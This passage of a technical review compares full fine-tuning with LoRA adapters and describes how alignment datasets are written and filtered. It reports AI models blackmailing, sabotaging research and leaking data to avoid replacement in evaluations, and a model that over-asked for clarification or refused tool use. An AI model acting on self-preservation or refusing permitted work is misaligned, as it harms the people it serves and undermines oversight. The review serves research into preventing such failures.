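Measurements on larger models also suggest that full fine-tuning keeps much of the original structure. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. Biderman and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B after full-weight training on code. The weight change had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, but the strengths in the fine-tuned matrix were almost the same as in the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions and almost never added new ones. Neither study tested adversarial prompts, so the results don't show which behaviours survived.

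A behaviour might also depend on only a few directions, as one of de Guzman's readers suspected. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite earlier work that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by training a small number of parameters. If the choice between refusing and complying is similarly low-dimensional, an adapter could change it about as well as full fine-tuning could. A prompt that pushed the model's internal states back along those few directions could then undo the change made by either method. Full fine-tuning made high-rank changes to Llama-2-7B, but Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution may still exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find one.

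De Guzman's results contradict the strong version of his claim. Version 3 still failed on about a third of the adversarial prompts, even though he trained every weight. An adapter might have done worse, but testing that would require several runs of each method on the same ten datasets, with both trained until they fit the data equally well.

### What Biderman and colleagues found

There is better evidence that full fine-tuning helps a model learn more from a large dataset. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, updating either all the weights or only adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256. They tested both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of plain text and supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. They measured learning with programming problems and school maths problems. They measured forgetting with the average score on three tests of common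 sense and basic science, where a lower score means more forgetting.

| Training | Best target score, full | Best target score, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Maths, plain text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Code, SFT | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Maths, SFT | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

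The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the general score after SFT on code, which is for rank 64. Some general scores come from longer runs than the best target scores beside them.

On plain text, even the largest adapter learned less than full fine-tuning. Document training also uses plain text, so a developer with a very large set of documents has a reason to train every weight. De Guzman's stages had only about 500 samples each, which an adapter could probably have fitted.

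*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that, after SFT on code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and forgot less. On maths, the difference in forgetting was under one percentage point, and the researchers judged full fine-tuning the better compromise.

A model that learns less might forget less only because it has changed less. To rule this out, Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that processes text but does not generate it, until adapters and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy on each of six classification tasks. The models trained with adapters still forgot less of the pretraining data at the usual settings. At high learning rates, however, they forgot more than the fully fine-tuned models, although accuracy on the new task differed little.

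### A full sweep reverses the ranking

Biderman and colleagues tried many learning rates for each method but compared the two at the rates that gave the best target scores. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, kept every rate in the comparison. They also evaluated checkpoints from partway through each run and plotted the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each method reached.

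Suppose full fine-tuning scores 65% on maths and 55% on general tests at the learning rate that is best for maths, while an adapter at its own best rate scores 63% and 57%. The adapter has learned less maths but forgotten less general ability. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning might score 64% and 58%, which beats the adapter on both. Comparing only the best maths scores would miss that checkpoint.

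Liu and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They pretrained a 123-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch, then fine-tuned it with all weights or with adapters of rank 4 to 128. For every adapter checkpoint, some full-weight checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama-2-7B, which they trained on the same maths questions as Biderman and colleagues. When they kept only the learning rate with the best maths score for each method, they reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

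Full fine-tuning had this advantage only when it used the same optimizer as pretraining, or one from the same family. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and another with a newer optimizer called Muon. Each model forgot less when fine-tuned with its pretraining optimizer than with the other one. They argue that an optimizer shapes a model's internal activity during pretraining, and that later updates do less damage if they fit that shape. Their supporting proof relies on several simplifying assumptions, including a quadratic approximation of forgetting.

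The reversal is convincing for maths but less secure elsewhere. Maths was the only subject in the 7B experiment, and full fine-tuning already had the better trade-off on that dataset in 2024. Adapters had their clearest advantage on code, which Liu and colleagues did not test at that size. They also list GPT-2 adapter settings only for maths. A developer can find the best full-weight checkpoint only by measuring forgetting across many runs, which takes much more compute than training once at a standard learning rate.

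### Four tasks in a row

These comparisons all involve a single stage of fine-tuning. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-base, another small text classifier, on four tasks in sequence. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Pandey defined forgetting as the drop in accuracy on a task from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence, averaged over the first three tasks.

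Over five runs, forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with a rank-8 adapter. Full fine-tuning still had higher final accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for the adapter.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much each model had learned in the first place. The last task has no later stage to damage it, so average accuracy straight after training is the final accuracy plus three quarters of the average forgetting:

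full: 64.5 + 0.75 × 19.9 ≈ 79.4%

LoRA: 59.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 ≈ 60.0%

The adapter was already almost 20 points behind before any forgetting. Always giving the more common answer scores about 53%, 68%, 69% and 51% on the standard test sets for these tasks, an average of 60%. The adapter may therefore have learned almost nothing, which would leave it little to forget.

The learning rate is the likely reason. Pandey used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, while Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Results from a longer sequence of six tasks also suggest that the rate was too low for the adapter. Its average forgetting rose to 5.6%, but its accuracy on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences have the same meaning, fell by about 36 points. A model would show the same drop, from about 68% to 32%, if it switched from always answering that the sentences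 match to never saying so.

Pandey attributes the low forgetting to the frozen weights. When he trained only the last two of BERT's twelve layers, with 86.5% of the parameters frozen, forgetting was 14.8%. It fell to 5.2% with 95.1% frozen and to 3.1% when he trained only the classification head. Freezing probably protects earlier tasks, but it also limits learning, and the two effects are hard to separate without knowing each version's accuracy straight after training.

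### Where the two methods forget about equally

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found no clear difference in forgetting between training all weights and training rank-8 adapters throughout the network. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each way to translate between English and a few other languages. Both versions lost a similar amount of their ability to translate between language pairs missing from the training data.

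The amount of data mattered more than the choice of method. With 117,000 sentence pairs, Qwen forgot little under either method, and with 54 million it forgot much more. In a separate test with 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair from the same source, forgetting grew at each step. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones from the same family.

An adapter that learns as much as full fine-tuning can also forget as much. *Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* compares the two methods for teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts. On medical questions, the fully trained model learned 27.1% of the facts it hadn't known and forgot 46.5% of those it had. The adapter learned 27.4% and forgot 50.4%. The two methods were also close on three other datasets, and the adapter forgot slightly less on two of them. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation (2025)* also starts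 from the observation that ordinary LoRA loses a substantial amount of earlier ability, and adds a penalty to reduce this forgetting.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies chose learning rates. Pandey gave both methods the same rate, Biderman and colleagues gave each the rate at which it learned most, and Liu, Wang and Zhang compared the methods across all the rates they had tried. A method can do better in one of these comparisons and worse in another. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining (2026)* also attributes forgetting partly to how training proceeds, not only to how much a model can hold.

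Adapters seem to be more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a badly chosen learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation (2026)* compares the methods on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57% at rates the researchers had fixed in advance. Those rates turned out to be four times too high for both methods. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the methods, and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The learning rate also matters when comparing versions of LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested nine proposed improvements against the original and found that all of them ended within 1–2% of each other once each had a suitable rate.

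The distance between the new task and what the model already does may explain the translation result. Liu and Niehues suggest that their models could already translate well, so neither method had to change them much, whereas code requires a larger shift. Biderman and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since code caused more forgetting than maths and showed a larger gap between methods. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because training on 54 million sentence pairs caused serious forgetting without a clear gap between the two methods.

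The number of stages can reverse the ranking too. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. After the first task the two methods were equally accurate. By the end, adapters of every rank had lost more on the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning had, and the lowest ranks had lost the most. (The "full" runs appear to have left the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, fixed.)

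The researchers trace this to what they call intruder dimensions, strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the base model's. Each adapter added its own, and merging let them accumulate. To test whether these directions caused forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama-2-7B model with an adapter trained on maths. Cutting it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered the maths score by only 0.1%.

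This result seems to contradict Pandey's, since both studies trained small classifiers on several tasks in sequence. The learning rates may account for much of the difference. Shuttleworth and colleagues used 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for a rank-8 adapter, more than seven times Pandey's rate, and their adapters learned the individual tasks as well as full fine-tuning did. Their result is therefore the better guide to a pipeline in which the model must learn something at every stage, although they tested a small classifier, not a model that writes text.

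Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them. That works for unrelated tasks, where the developer can load whichever adapter the user needs. It does not suit a pipeline like de Guzman's, where the model is supposed to learn to refuse while keeping everything the earlier stages taught it.

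## Writing and filtering the datasets for each stage

The texts in each stage's dataset must themselves show the wanted behaviour, whether a developer trains every weight or an adapter. De Guzman had ChatGPT do most of the writing. Researchers at three large AI companies put far more work into their datasets, and some measured which parts of that work made a difference.

### Eighty answers from a hired writer

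In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) set out to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects. They wrote a position for each of eight categories, including health, terrorism and human characteristics. On human characteristics, for example, the model was to treat beauty and likeability as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Ten questions targeted subjects the model had handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" The other 70 covered broad topics like history and technology.

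For most model sizes, training made two passes through the 80 examples in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates. De Guzman's first build made more updates than that in three stages. The paper does not specify whether the updates changed all the weights.

Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. On human characteristics, the original model averaged 2.55 and the fine-tuned one 4.35. On terrorism, the average rose only from 3.26 to 3.47. The largest models improved most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training data, so memorised answers cannot explain much of the gain. A control model trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia also became less toxic, but by a smaller amount, so good prose alone accounted for part of the change.

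Human scores influenced the dataset, although no one ranked answers to produce training data. After a first round of tests, Solaiman and Dennison used the results to find weaknesses and improve the examples.

### Good conduct, with and without reasons

Anthropic began its work on training data after its models failed the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which a model acts as an agent in a simulated workplace and discovers that it could protect itself or its goal by doing harm. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the safety data, which consisted almost entirely of chat and did not show the model using tools.

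Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of "honeypots", in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers sampled responses from the model and used a language model judge to discard every transcript in which the assistant acted unethically. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They do not specify, for this or any of their other experiments, whether they trained all the weights or an adapter.

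They found the small effect surprising, but filtering a model's own responses can't teach it very much. Let p be the model's distribution over responses and A the set of responses that pass the filter. Training on the filtered set pulls the model towards p(y | A). The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, is in this case

KL(p(· | A) ‖ p) = log(1 / P(A))

If the model already behaves well 78% of the time, this is log(1/0.78), or about 0.25. Short of memorising the transcripts, training can lower the average loss per response by only that much, and these transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. Most of them are close to what the model would have written anyway. (The model may have behaved better or worse on the training scenarios than its 22% on the tests.)

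The next dataset used the same kind of scenario, but the researchers changed how the model answered by adding a paragraph to the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before a conversation). The paragraph described an AI that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They deleted it before training. If s is the added paragraph, x the rest of the prompt and y the response, the responses come from p(y | s, x), while training raises p(y | x), so the model learns to respond without the paragraph as it did with it.

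This cut misalignment to about 3%. The assistant refuses the bait in both datasets, but with the instruction it more often cites its values when explaining why. In one example with the instruction, an AI recognises that its employer is judging it by an unfair measure, notes that changing the records would be falsification, and plans to object openly. These reasons appear in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning.

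Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from good conduct with good reasons than from good conduct alone. The experiment supports this but does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction also asked for deference and openness, which could help by themselves. The number of examples does not explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons.

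A developer who relies on training scenarios this close to the test may fix the test result but lose the ability to see the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

### The difficult-advice pipeline

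In the researchers' best dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act with less human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The approval rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a new threshold, saying the choice belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It then suggests ways to speed up human approval and to automate only what is easy to reverse.

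Claude produced the dataset in these steps:

1. **Split the constitution.** Anthropic's constitution is a long document on how Claude should think, behave and weigh its goals. The pipeline breaks it into sections and draws out principles relevant to the problem.
2. **Write scenarios.** For each principle, Claude invents several types of request and a situation that would test the principle.
3. **Draft the prompt.** Claude turns the situation into a system prompt and a user's message.
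4. **Revise the prompt.** Claude reviews a trial exchange and makes the prompt more realistic. The guidance notes that people rarely introduce themselves by name or write in tidy paragraphs. It also warns against promising the model tools it can see it lacks, because the model then disputes the premise.
5. **Answer under an added instruction.** The model responds with a relevant part of the constitution in its system prompt.
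6. **Rewrite the answer.** A new instance of Claude reads the whole exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.
7. **Remove the instruction.** Training uses the prompt without the added text, followed by the rewritten answer.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
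| Honeypots, answered under an instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypots, even though the model never acts as an agent in the advice data. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise the test.

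Most of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Without it, misalignment was 19%, compared with 22% for the model with no added training. The unrevised answers had already been written with the constitution in view, and for honeypots an instruction alone had reduced misalignment to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps Claude already gave sensible advice by default, so the unrevised answers, like the filtered honeypots, contained little that was new to it.

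Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data and was then trained on it. The researchers preferred it to the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to agentic misalignment. Sonnet 4 initially failed 22% of the time, and training on the examples it had written reduced that rate to about 1%. It could apply the constitution when it was given the text and a chance to revise its answer, and training made it do so more often without either.

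The recipe also works on small open models. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write, rewrite and score about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution. They made a matching control set from a handbook on careful work that contained nothing about values. On each set, they trained two kinds of small add-on: rank-4 LoRA adapters and modules that change the model's activations. They did not test full-weight training. In the agentic tests, training on the constitution data almost stopped Qwen3.5-4B from leaking embarrassing information. Subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter preserved this benefit, so it probably came from the values rather than the polished style both sets shared.

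### Documents and stories

Anthropic also used document training. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

To change those expectations, they had Claude generate documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, and wrote several documents for each subtype. A new instance rewrote every draft, and a scoring step removed those that did not fit the constitution. They told Claude to make some documents critical and others friendly, and to leave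 out dates, named experts and other claims about the outside world, because invented facts could teach the model to make things up. They also banned names such as Chen and Sarah to avoid repetition.

The stories show AI characters behaving well, and the narration gives their reasons. None was specifically about blackmail. One batch of about 12,000 depicted good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding this batch to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have the same effect.

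For these experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on the documents and then on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large corpus that emphasised positive stories, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared with the advice results, because it comes from a different starting point and counts only blackmail. Blackmail was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the advice dataset. They think the best strategy is to train on documents first and then on demonstrations, and they report that the gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

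The researchers also tested whether documents were the right format. Claude turned each document into a chat by writing a question and lightly rephrasing the document as the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining and learns from chats mainly how to use them. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might even teach it that the assistant makes things up.

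*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which Kutasov and colleagues cite in support, suggests a simpler explanation. Slocum and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.3 70B to make it believe false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. Chats were less effective than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's answers, as is usual in SFT, but worked equally well when it also covered the user's text. Masking the user's text may therefore have caused much of the chats' disadvantage, at least for isolated facts.

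Their experiments also varied the number of different prompts used to generate a fixed corpus of 40,000 documents. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the false fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. Revising the documents once strengthened the model's belief, while a second revision had no effect or did slight harm. Stating the fact clearly and consistently mattered much more than making the documents look real.

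### The Gemini 3 Flash study

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash, a widely used commercial model. The team made a short list of traits it wanted the model to have, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, write documents about a world in which Gemini had those traits and chats in which the assistant displayed them. The team did not specify in its post whether it trained all the weights or an adapter.

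Their chat pipeline closely follows the one for difficult advice but adds a check on the prompts. Before settling on a prompt, they looked at how the model answered it with no instruction. If the answer was full of platitudes, they could change the prompt to require closer engagement with the details. After the rewrite, one filter removed unrealistic or poor answers and another removed prompts that were too similar.

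Each training chat had only one turn, while the tests included long conversations and tasks with tools. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm his delusions. In another, an auditing model tried for five turns to get the model to violate a particular trait, adjusting its pressure as it went. Training on the chats improved every alignment result, though some only mildly, and training on the documents improved most of them.

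The documents were harder to get right, and the team spent many weeks without a positive result. Two of the changes they credit concern the writing. They began to plan each document around which trait it would show, how, and why the action displayed that trait. They also replaced the list of traits with a fuller description that explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to follow it. They did not test these changes separately. They advise developers on a budget to save the best model for critique and rewriting, which agrees with Anthropic's much clearer result on the final rewrite.

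### Patterns that no single example shows

In an early attempt to teach "appropriate agency", Google DeepMind wrote examples in which the user left out something important and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but after training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

The loss did not penalize this behavior. If every question in a dataset is missing some detail and every answer asks for it, a model that asks only when something is missing and a model that always asks have the same loss on every example. Which one training produces depends on what the model did before and on which habit is easier to learn. The invented assistant whose last training stage contained only refusals had the same problem.

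A person who reads examples one at a time will not notice this, so the team built a procedure that looks at many together:

- **Scan:** A language model reads batches of transcripts and lists the patterns that recur within each batch.
- **Cluster:** The procedure merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
- **Count:** For each remaining pattern, a language model checks a larger sample and counts the matches, using both a loose and a strict definition.

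The researchers found many documents with the same plot, in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. They added this "conversion arc" to a list of things the writing model should avoid.

They also tested removing such patterns. In the chats, more than 20% of answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and more than 20% opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. The team filtered out each pattern in turn and retrained. The share of the model's answers that opened with validation fell from 26% to 20%, and the share that opened with direct agreement or disagreement fell from 52% to 41%. Both fell by only about a fifth, so the patterns must come largely from somewhere else, perhaps the ordinary chat data or weaker examples that the filter missed.

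The researchers had suspected that emotional openings made the model more likely to confirm delusions. On a test for confirming delusions, the retrained model scored about the same as the model trained on all the chats. The scan had found a real pattern, but there was no sign that it caused this harm.

Similar problems occur in much larger datasets. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data. About 250 of some 940,000 examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. They then trained models with different numbers of these examples, though they do not specify whether all the weights changed. Removing the corrections or adding correctly answered questions about real inventions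 reduced the false denials. Adding examples preserves the lesson of correcting false premises while showing the model when not to apply it. For the Gemini problem, the equivalent would be adding complete questions that the assistant answers.

Other patterns link a prompt's style to an irrelevant response. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded requests with computer code, apparently because words such as "elucidate" appear mostly in its coding data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) automatically searched Tülu 3's training data for prompt features that occur together with response features. They found maths problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct".

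All these methods detect things that appear too often and are less suited to finding what is missing. Google DeepMind's synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and training sometimes made the model worse at using tools. In some tests, this poorer tool use looked like a principled refusal to act.

### Where human judgement enters

People write the rules. Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on US and international human rights law, and they acknowledge that these reflect one cultural lens. They think no single entity should decide what behaviour is appropriate everywhere. Writing a constitution involves the same kind of choice. It sets out how the model should prioritise its goals, so it contains a human ranking of values even though no one ranks answers.

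The scenarios depend on what the researchers are worried about. Claude generated the principles for the advice dataset after reading a summary of the risk that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests. A failure no one has thought of is unlikely to appear in such a summary. The safety data for Claude 4 had almost no tool use because chat data had been sufficient for earlier models.

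Someone has to write the standard that a filter applies. Anthropic told the model reviewing its documents that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice. A stricter company could give the opposite instruction and get a more cautious model from the same drafts. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the honeypots with Anthropic's RLHF reward model, but this worked even worse than the language-model judge.

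The rewriting model introduces its own preferences, some of which probably came from earlier human feedback, as with Tülu 3's data. It might also pass on traits that no reader would notice. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated texts. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. They do not specify in their summary whether they trained all the weights.

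Full-weight training may reduce this risk. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a model to love wolves, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter, but only to 10.3% with a rank-512 adapter. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. But they used numbers rather than paraphrases, so full-weight training might not block the transfer that Gisler and colleagues found.

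## How an earlier stage changes what a later stage teaches

The examples in even a carefully written and filtered dataset usually fit more than one lesson, and the loss is the same whichever of those lessons the model learns. This is how Gemini learned to ask for clarification even when no information was missing.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how an earlier stage can help. Let A and B be two lessons and D the demonstrations. Then

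P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The last ratio compares how well the two lessons predict the demonstrations. If both predict them equally well, the ratio is 1, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change the odds. P(A) / P(B) is the odds before the stage begins, which an earlier stage can change. If earlier training on documents has made A nine times as likely as B, A stays nine times as likely after any number of demonstrations that both lessons predict equally well. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, so the formula is only a guide to what to expect.

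### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

Li and colleagues based an experiment on this idea. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In model spec midtraining, the developer first trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on demonstrations of the behaviour.

The demonstrations in the simplest test expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In many of them, the user asked whether the assistant liked a cheese and told it not to explain. Someone might have these tastes because they value cheap, widely available things, because they favour American products, or just because they like those cheeses.

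Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each of the first two reasons and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about each. They used 6,400 documents for the pro-America version, including surveys, product reviews and a podcast transcript. About 1,400 of these concerned the assistant's "Core Nationalistic Philosophy", and others covered which cheeses count as American or how the assistant should talk about its preferences.

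Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Li and colleagues tested them on subjects the conversations had not covered. They repeated the training with four random seeds. The first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

They also trained models on the documents followed by ordinary chat data that didn't mention cheese. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. This control matters because the documents name the value outright, so training on 1,400 texts about a nationalistic philosophy might lead a model to give pro-American answers whatever it trains on next.

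### Whether the documents changed the lesson

For the documents to change what the demonstrations teach, the two stages together must do more than their separate effects added up. Let T be how often a model expresses the value, with subscripts for documents (d) and cheese demonstrations (c). The extra effect of combining them is

T(d,c) − T(c) − T(d) + T(neither)

Suppose a model favours cheap things 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with documents alone, 30% with demonstrations alone and 55% with both. The documents add 25 points with or without the demonstrations, so the formula gives 55 − 30 − 45 + 20 = 0. The documents do not change what the demonstrations teach, even though the combination scores highest.

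In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced the cheese experiment as closely as the published material allowed, then calculated this quantity for six models. They do not say whether the reproduction trained all the weights.

| Model | Extra effect, affordability | Extra effect, pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 points | +16.0 points |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
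| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was borderline and five could have been zero. On Llama, the model family in the original experiment, the extra effect appeared for one value but not the other. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent at this scale. They trained each version once, so their error bars leave out variation between training runs, and that variation may explain some of the inconsistency. The documents do sometimes seem to change what models learn from the cheese conversations, but a developer couldn't count on this for any given model and value.

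### The safety experiment

Li and colleagues then tested the method on the agentic misalignment evaluation. In their version, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations with no tools, so the test was well out of distribution.

The spec covered self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

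The researchers compared documents alone, demonstrations alone, and documents followed by demonstrations. Some demonstrations included the assistant's written reasoning before its answer, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an earlier method that trains models to reason about safety rules. The control model had only ordinary instruction tuning. Baines and colleagues later re-tested the released models, with these results:

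| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-test | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Qwen2.5 misbehaved in almost half of the tests when trained on demonstrations alone, and training it on documents before the demonstrations nearly eliminated the problem. Baines and colleagues also trained their own version, which misbehaved in 6% of tests, so the result doesn't depend on a single trained model.

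On Qwen3, the demonstrations cut misalignment by 40 points, and the documents removed another seven in the original test and about three in the re-test. Li and colleagues write that neither stage alone comes close to the combination, which is true of Qwen2.5 but overstated for Qwen3 when the demonstrations include reasoning.

On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also did better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could be useful to developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because training directly on approved reasoning may teach the model what its reasoning should look like and so make that reasoning less informative.

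These experiments all seem to have used LoRA adapters. Li released the models under the account name chloeli, and both *qwen-2.5-32b-baseline* and *qwen-3-32b-baseline* are rank-64 LoRA adapters. Baines and colleagues followed the paper's LoRA recipe when they retrained the safety models. The cheese experiment probably used adapters too, since *llama-3.1-8b-pro-difficulty-spec-msm*, a related document-trained model from the same account, is one. A reader on LessWrong asked whether the team had tried full fine-tuning. With full-weight training, a model would probably learn the documents at least as well, since Biderman and colleagues' adapters lagged behind full fine-tuning on plain text, but the effect on the agentic results is hard to predict.

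The Qwen models had also been through their makers' chat training before the experiment. Such training usually includes preference data, so the drop to 5% doesn't show that documents and demonstrations can replace that data.

### Fewer demonstrations

To see how much demonstration data the documents could save, Li and colleagues kept the document stage at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. The models that had read the documents did better at every size. They also needed far fewer demonstrations to reach a given level of misalignment:

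- about 40 times fewer on Qwen2.5-32B
- about 60 times fewer on Qwen3-32B, without written reasoning
- about 10 times fewer on Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning

These savings don't account for the work of producing the documents. If a demonstration averages 1,000 tokens, the 41 million tokens of documents contain as much text as 41,000 demonstrations, so a developer might save little or nothing overall. Using documents is still worthwhile if good ones are easier to produce than good demonstrations, or if one set supports several later stages. Each point in this comparison also comes from a single training run.

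With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 showed almost no misalignment with or without the documents. The documents may no longer matter at that volume, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues take the first possibility seriously and suggest that the documents' benefit might not last if a developer does extensive reasoning training afterwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of a different kind of document tended to disappear after such training.

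### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

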